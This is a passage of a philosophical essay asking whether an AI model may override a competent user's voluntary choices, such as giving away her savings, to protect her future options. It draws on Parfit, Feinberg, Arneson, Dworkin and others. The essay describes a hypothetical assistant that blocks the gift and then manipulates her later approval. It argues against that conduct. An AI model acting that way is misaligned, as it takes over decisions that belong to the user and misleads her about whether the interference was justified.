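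The sum also treats freedom lost in an accident as interchangeable with freedom taken by another person. Arneson (1980) objected to this in *Mill versus paternalism* by distinguishing freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Interference may give a person more freedom later, but it always reduces her autonomy, because somebody else has made the decision. Arneson now thinks his early defence of a position close to hard anti-paternalism was neither very consistent nor very successful. The distinction still seems right, though, and it means a gain in later options can't simply cancel the loss of a decision.

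### Are future selves like other people?

The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a more radical defence of interference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that psychological connection, such as shared memories, beliefs and character, is what matters in a person's survival, and that it comes in degrees. A woman of 30 may have little in common with the woman of 80 she will become. Parfit compared future selves to future generations, who have no vote on what people do today. He concluded that it is wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else, and that other people ought to prevent such acts. His example was a boy who starts smoking and so causes great suffering to the man he becomes fifty years later.

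Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, applies this to medicine and argues that the case for interfering grows stronger as the connection between the two selves grows weaker. In one of his examples, John read a novel in his twenties about a man who makes decisions by rolling dice. He began doing the same, and one roll led him to sign an instruction that doctors should not resuscitate him. He soon gave up the dice but never revisited the instruction, and at 50 he collapsed at a party. Wilkinson suggests that such instructions should stop being binding after a certain time unless people formally review them. That seems sensible, though a doctor could reach the same conclusion without relying on Parfit, by doubting that John still wants what he signed.

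Parfit's view provides less support for blocking the woman's gift than it might seem to. Even if she will be a different person at 80, and that older woman would no doubt like to have the money, giving it to a charity isn't the same as stealing it from her. Wilkinson himself accepts limits on forcing people to help strangers. He imagines that Cain refuses to donate part of his liver to his dying brother Abel. Cain may be behaving badly, but doctors shouldn't operate on him against his will.

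So the older woman would need some claim on the savings before an assistant could hold them for her. She might have one if people have special duties to their later selves, as parents have to their children. Parents owe their children food and shelter, but few people would say they also owe them an inheritance. Parfit's view might therefore justify protecting enough money for the woman to live on, but not all her savings.

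*Reasons and Persons* also raises the question of who has authority over a series of selves. One answer is that a person owns all her selves and may shape their lives as she likes. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* replies that only the self who exists at the time makes a decision, and asks why that self should be free to decide for all the later ones. This is a fair question, but it applies to the assistant too. If a person has no authority over who she will be in thirty years, it is hard to see how the company that makes her assistant could have it.

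Parfit's view also has an odd consequence for suicide, because someone who dies has no later self to suffer the harm. Wilkinson therefore accepts that his principle may give doctors less reason to prevent a death than an injury the patient would survive. Yet saving someone's life is the clearest way to protect her later choices, so anyone defending that kind of interference needs a different argument.

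### Who is in charge of a person's future?

Feinberg holds that the present self is in charge of the future one. As Arneson explains this view, a person may choose whether to save for her old age, and she may take on debts that remain binding even if she later thinks them unwise.

Arneson illustrates the point with young adults who start smoking because it suits the image they want. They know that older smokers tend to regret starting, since older people care more about health and less about style. Because they have predicted this regret correctly and decided to accept it, their choice is voluntary enough that a soft paternalist can't ban cigarettes to protect them from it.

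In 2002, a writer for the Cato Institute made a similar objection to economists who defended cigarette taxes on behalf of smokers' future selves. The writer shared the future self's dislike of smoking, but wanted to act on it freely, not because of a tax.

Slavery contracts are the hardest case for Feinberg. If a person has authority over her future, it seems that she should be able to sign that authority away, and Arneson reads Feinberg as accepting that she may give up even her sovereignty. But Feinberg didn't want courts to enforce such contracts. In *Legal Paternalism*, he suggested a soft paternalist solution in which courts could presume that every slavery contract was involuntary. The standard of voluntariness for such a terrible and irreversible choice would be extremely high, and testing whether people met it would be expensive and unreliable, so this presumption would be the least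 risky policy.

This solution rests on a practical limit, so it would fail if someone invented a cheap and reliable test. It is also easier to accept because the rule takes away so little. If a court refuses to enforce the contract, the man can still serve his master for as long as he likes, but he is free to leave.

An assistant can't treat the gift the same way. Once the charity has the money, the woman can get it back only if someone takes it from the charity. To keep her options open, the assistant would have to stop her from giving at all, which is much more than a court does to the willing slave.

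### Would she thank the assistant later?

When parents restrict a child, Dworkin says, they are betting that the child will come to see the restrictions as wise. An assistant might make the same bet about the woman and her savings.

An intervention can change the person who later judges it. Becoming a parent, for example, often changes what someone cares about. Wilkinson cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls such experiences transformative. A woman who has a child may be very glad that she did. If someone had prevented it, she might have been just as glad of the years she spent on her career. If she would approve of either life afterwards, her approval can't show which one an outsider should have chosen for her.

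A lifelong vow raises the same problem. After thirty years in a convent, a nun will probably judge her vow by the values of the convent. If her family had talked her out of it, she would judge their interference by the values of whatever life she led instead.

An assistant also has more ways to influence later approval than most parents do. It could block the gift and then spend years telling the woman that keeping the money was sensible. Users seem to rate disempowering conversations fairly highly, so her thanks would be poor evidence that the assistant had been right.

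Later approval isn't necessary to justify interference either. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web as *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten discusses Mill's example of a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge. Even if the man condemns the passer-by who pulled him back, the interference wasn't wrong, provided that the passer-by didn't know he would object. But once he has objected, it would be wrong to pull him back again.

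Later approval therefore matters mainly as evidence of what someone wanted at the time. If a man is relieved in the morning that his friend took his phone away while he was drunk, his relief suggests that he never really meant to resign. For a voluntary choice like the gift, an assistant usually can't establish that interfering would lead to more approval than leaving the person alone. It could establish this for the smokers, since their regret is predictable. But it still couldn't answer Feinberg's objection that the decision belongs to the smokers now, because being grateful decades later isn't the same as giving permission.

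### Which options are worth protecting?

If future agency means having more options, it is easy to show that blocking the gift increases the woman's future agency. Showing that the extra options are worth having is harder, particularly if she will never use them.

Some unused options do have value. Money in the bank protects her if she changes her mind or falls ill. An unused option can also change what a choice means. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a person who is fasting may eat no more than a person who is starving, but could have chosen to eat. This point supports the woman's case at least as much as the assistant's, though. If it matters that she could have done otherwise, then the option of giving everything away is valuable too, even to people who would never take it, because someone who keeps her savings only because her assistant won't release them hasn't chosen to be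 thrifty.

Some options also exist only because people can give up others. Part of the point of lifelong vows, and of many marriages and promises, is that they can't easily be undone. An assistant that always kept a way out for its user would take away her ability to make such binding commitments.

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build on the capability approach, which Sen developed with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, to decide which options count. They single out two kinds. The first is the basic capabilities that anyone needs to plan a life, such as health, bodily safety and the ability to reason about what to do. The second is the lives that best serve a person's own considered values. A system that adds any other kind of option, as a speaker that plays music on command does for many people, gives only a weak benefit.

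They state the protection for a person's own plans as a condition that any acceptable interaction with her has to meet:

$$\forall b\in M(Q,v)\ \ \exists b'\in Q'\ \ \big(v(b')\succeq v(b)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of lives open to her before the interaction, $Q'$ is the set open to her afterwards, and $v$ scores each life separately on each of her goals. One life beats another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. $M(Q,v)$ contains the lives in $Q$ that no other life in $Q$ beats. For each life in $M(Q,v)$, $Q'$ must contain a life that is at least as good on every goal.

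Suppose the woman has two goals, helping the charity and living comfortably, and scores each out of ten. Giving everything away scores (10, 2), giving half scores (5, 6) and keeping it all scores (0, 8). None of these beats another on both goals, so the condition protects all three. If the assistant blocks the full gift, it breaks the condition, because no remaining option scores 10 for helping the charity. It can't make up for this by finding her a hundred new ways to spend the money, each scoring (0, 7). An assistant that counted options would count these as a large gain, even though she would prefer keeping the money to any of them.

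London and Heidari do allow some paternalism. In their example, a man is so absorbed in conversation with a friend that he boards the wrong train, and the friend drags him off. They think this is justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man doesn't realise he is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm harms him less than the wrong journey would. Feinberg would call this soft paternalism. An assistant that speaks to the woman every day has time to tell her what it knows, so blocking her gift would hardly ever meet these conditions.

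Their framework is less clear about choices that would leave a person without the basic capabilities. They accept that someone's considered plans might take her below the minimum, and they think society can go only so far in forcing her to stay above it, out of respect for her. But they also think society can reasonably take steps to prohibit climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the conditions for justified paternalism hold. The model covers only the options people have before they choose, so it doesn't settle whether the woman may choose a life that leaves her without enough to eat in ten years.

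An appeal to more options can still justify very small interferences. Arneson points out that the same right can protect things of very different importance. For example, the right not to have one's property stolen covers even a spare shirt button, whose loss hardly matters. Taking two minutes of the woman's time to protect decades of choices might be a good trade. But taking away the one option she most wants to use, for the sake of many that she doesn't, is a bad trade by her own values. An assistant could call it good only by counting her options instead of applying her values, which it has no authority to do.

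### Keeping someone able to choose

The argument is much stronger when a choice would destroy the person's ability to make any others. Dworkin suggests thinking of paternalism in such cases as insurance. People know that they are sometimes irrational, frightened or depressed, so they would have good reason to agree in advance to some protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. All three features matter. Learning chess may take up someone's free time for decades and be hard to give up, but people don't need protection from it because it isn't dangerous.

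Addictive drugs are one of Dworkin's main examples, since they can damage a person's ability to make reasoned choices. But he adds that even heroin might not seriously disrupt someone's life if she had a cheap and reliable supply. In that case, a ban on the drug is partly responsible for the loss of agency it is meant to prevent.

Dworkin sees no reason why rational people would agree to an absolute ban on suicide, but he thinks they would accept a compulsory waiting period. He imagines a board of a psychologist and someone chosen by the applicant. The board would have to meet and talk to the applicant, but he wouldn't need its approval. If the crisis passed, a delay of a few days would have preserved all his later choices.

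A soft paternalist would accept nearly all of this without appealing to future agency. We can see what future agency adds only when the person is calm, informed and determined. Arneson describes a young man, Tom, who wants to die because of some disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted or a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. Tom isn't ill, and he knows that he would get over it. If his choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg has to say that Tom has a right to act on it. Arneson thinks this shows a serious flaw in Feinberg's theory.

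Many people will agree with Arneson about Tom. A defender of Feinberg could doubt that anyone so upset about a rabbit is choosing voluntarily, but Arneson praises Feinberg for refusing to avoid hard cases this way. Arneson's own explanation is that everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of their life, for themselves or for others. This is a moral claim about how people should live, and building it into an assistant would be a major commitment for a developer.

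The ability to choose isn't infinitely valuable either. Arneson imagines that he is dying slowly, in severe pain that no drug can relieve, and can do nothing except crossword puzzles. He can still reason and choose, but it would be cruel to keep him alive just to preserve that ability. The value of being able to choose evidently depends on what a person can do with it.

Arneson also argues from fairness for interfering with voluntary choices. A ban on hard paternalism suits people who choose well, since they would gain little from protection, but it leaves people who choose badly, often through no fault of their own, to suffer the results. He thinks this gives society a reason to interfere, especially if society should give priority to people who are worse off. But an assistant that protects options doesn't pick out the people who choose badly. It would block a woman from making a gift that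 reduced her options, even if she had planned it carefully for ten years, and would do nothing for a man whose repeated foolish choices left his options intact.

The kind of interference matters as well as the size of the benefit. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares two people who want to make him more frugal. One refuses his birthday presents, and the other disables the adverts on his computer that encourage him to overspend. Even if both saved him the same amount, he thinks disabling the adverts would interfere more seriously with his agency. He argues that interference is hardest to justify when it affects which aims a person sees as worth pursuing, and easier to justify when it only stops her from acting on them.

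*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* disputes that ranking with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who doesn't want a blood transfusion. Doctors might hypnotise her so that she never thinks about the transfusion, or so that she can't move while they give it. Paralysing her would not obviously be the lesser wrong. How much avoiding the transfusion matters to her seems at least as important as which part of her decision-making the doctors interfere with.

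So most of the argument holds if future agency means being able to choose at all. That ability clearly matters, interference can sometimes preserve it, and preserving it can be worth a short loss of liberty. Feinberg and Arneson disagree about whether anyone is entitled to make that trade for a person whose choice is fully voluntary. Their disagreement mostly doesn't apply to the woman's gift, because she would still be able to choose after making it.

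Dworkin himself saw a danger in asking what rational people would agree to, because disagreements about what is rational can really be disagreements about values. A developer who thinks that no rational person would give away all their possessions could conclude that all rational people would want their assistants to prevent it, and so claim users' consent without asking them.

### Ulysses and actual consent

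In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks the crew may keep him there even if he claims to have changed his mind, because that is the change he wanted to guard against. Cholbi thinks the crew aren't acting paternalistically, because Ulysses consented beforehand.

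Ulysses's consent gives the crew the authority that the woman's assistant lacks, but that authority has little to do with future agency. The crew may tie him up because he asked them to, and they could equally carry out a request that left him with fewer options. Suppose the woman asked her assistant to send the money in a month and to ignore her if she lost her nerve. An assistant that respected her instructions would treat this request like a request to hold large payments. An empowerment maximiser would have a reason to honour the hold but resist the commitment to send the money, which suggests that it would rely on her consent only when doing so served its objective.

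It is harder to say how long such an instruction should last, and whether the woman who asked last year for a two-day hold on large payments may cancel it today. London and Heidari discuss software that people install to stop themselves from sending messages while drunk, for example by making them solve simple maths problems first. They also imagine an assistant that disconnects scam calls for an older person who knows she is vulnerable to them. They think such restrictions are acceptable because the person chose them herself, could foresee the behaviour she wanted to prevent, and limited their duration and scope.

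A two-day hold fits this description, so the assistant may keep to it even if the woman is impatient. An instruction never to let her give her savings away doesn't fit, because it has no end and would apply whatever her reasons were. It is more like the instruction that John signed after rolling dice. Even Ulysses gave his order with a particular danger in mind, and he would not have wanted the crew to leave him tied to the mast if the ship had caught fire.

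Choosing to use an assistant is much weaker consent than Ulysses gave. Dworkin thought that citizens could consent to a government that sometimes protects them from themselves, but he compared this to signing a blank cheque and wanted limits on it. He would have required the authorities to prove that a choice was harmful and to use the least restrictive remedy, even if it was expensive. Most users will never read a line in the terms of use about supporting their "long-term agency", and such a line includes none of these limits.

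### Why adults have no right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that children have a right to have their options kept open, so adults must protect certain choices for them until they are old enough to make them. A small child can't yet choose a career, for example, but her parents could rule out most careers by giving her very little education. An empowerment maximiser protects everyone's options in much the same way, which raises the question of why the protection should stop when the child grows up.

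One reason is that adults have an authority over their own lives that children lack. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, imagines a music fan called Fatima, who is damaging her hearing at loud concerts. If she is ten, her father does nothing wrong by keeping her at home. If she is an adult, a friend who hides her car keys to protect her hearing wrongs her. Groll thinks the friend would wrong her even by hiding his own keys to stop her from taking his car, although she has no right to use it. In his view, only a competent adult herself may act purely for her own good without anyone's permission. Presents and surprise parties are usually fine because people can reasonably assume they are welcome.

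Groll's argument shows only that hard paternalism is always wrong in some respect, and a large enough benefit might still outweigh that wrong. But the objection applies even if the assistant merely withholds its own help.

The purpose of the child's right is another reason for it to end. Parents keep a child's options open so that she can one day decide which to take and which to give up. If she still can't give up any of them as an adult, she never gets to make the decisions her parents were saving for her.

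A follower of Parfit might reply that the woman at 40 is related to herself at 70 roughly as a child is to the adult she will become. The comparison fails in an important respect, because a child has yet to gain some abilities, while a competent woman of 40 can already decide what to do with her money. The reply would also require her to keep putting the decision off. If she has to save it for herself at 70, then at 70 she will have to save it for herself at 80, and so on until she dies without making it.
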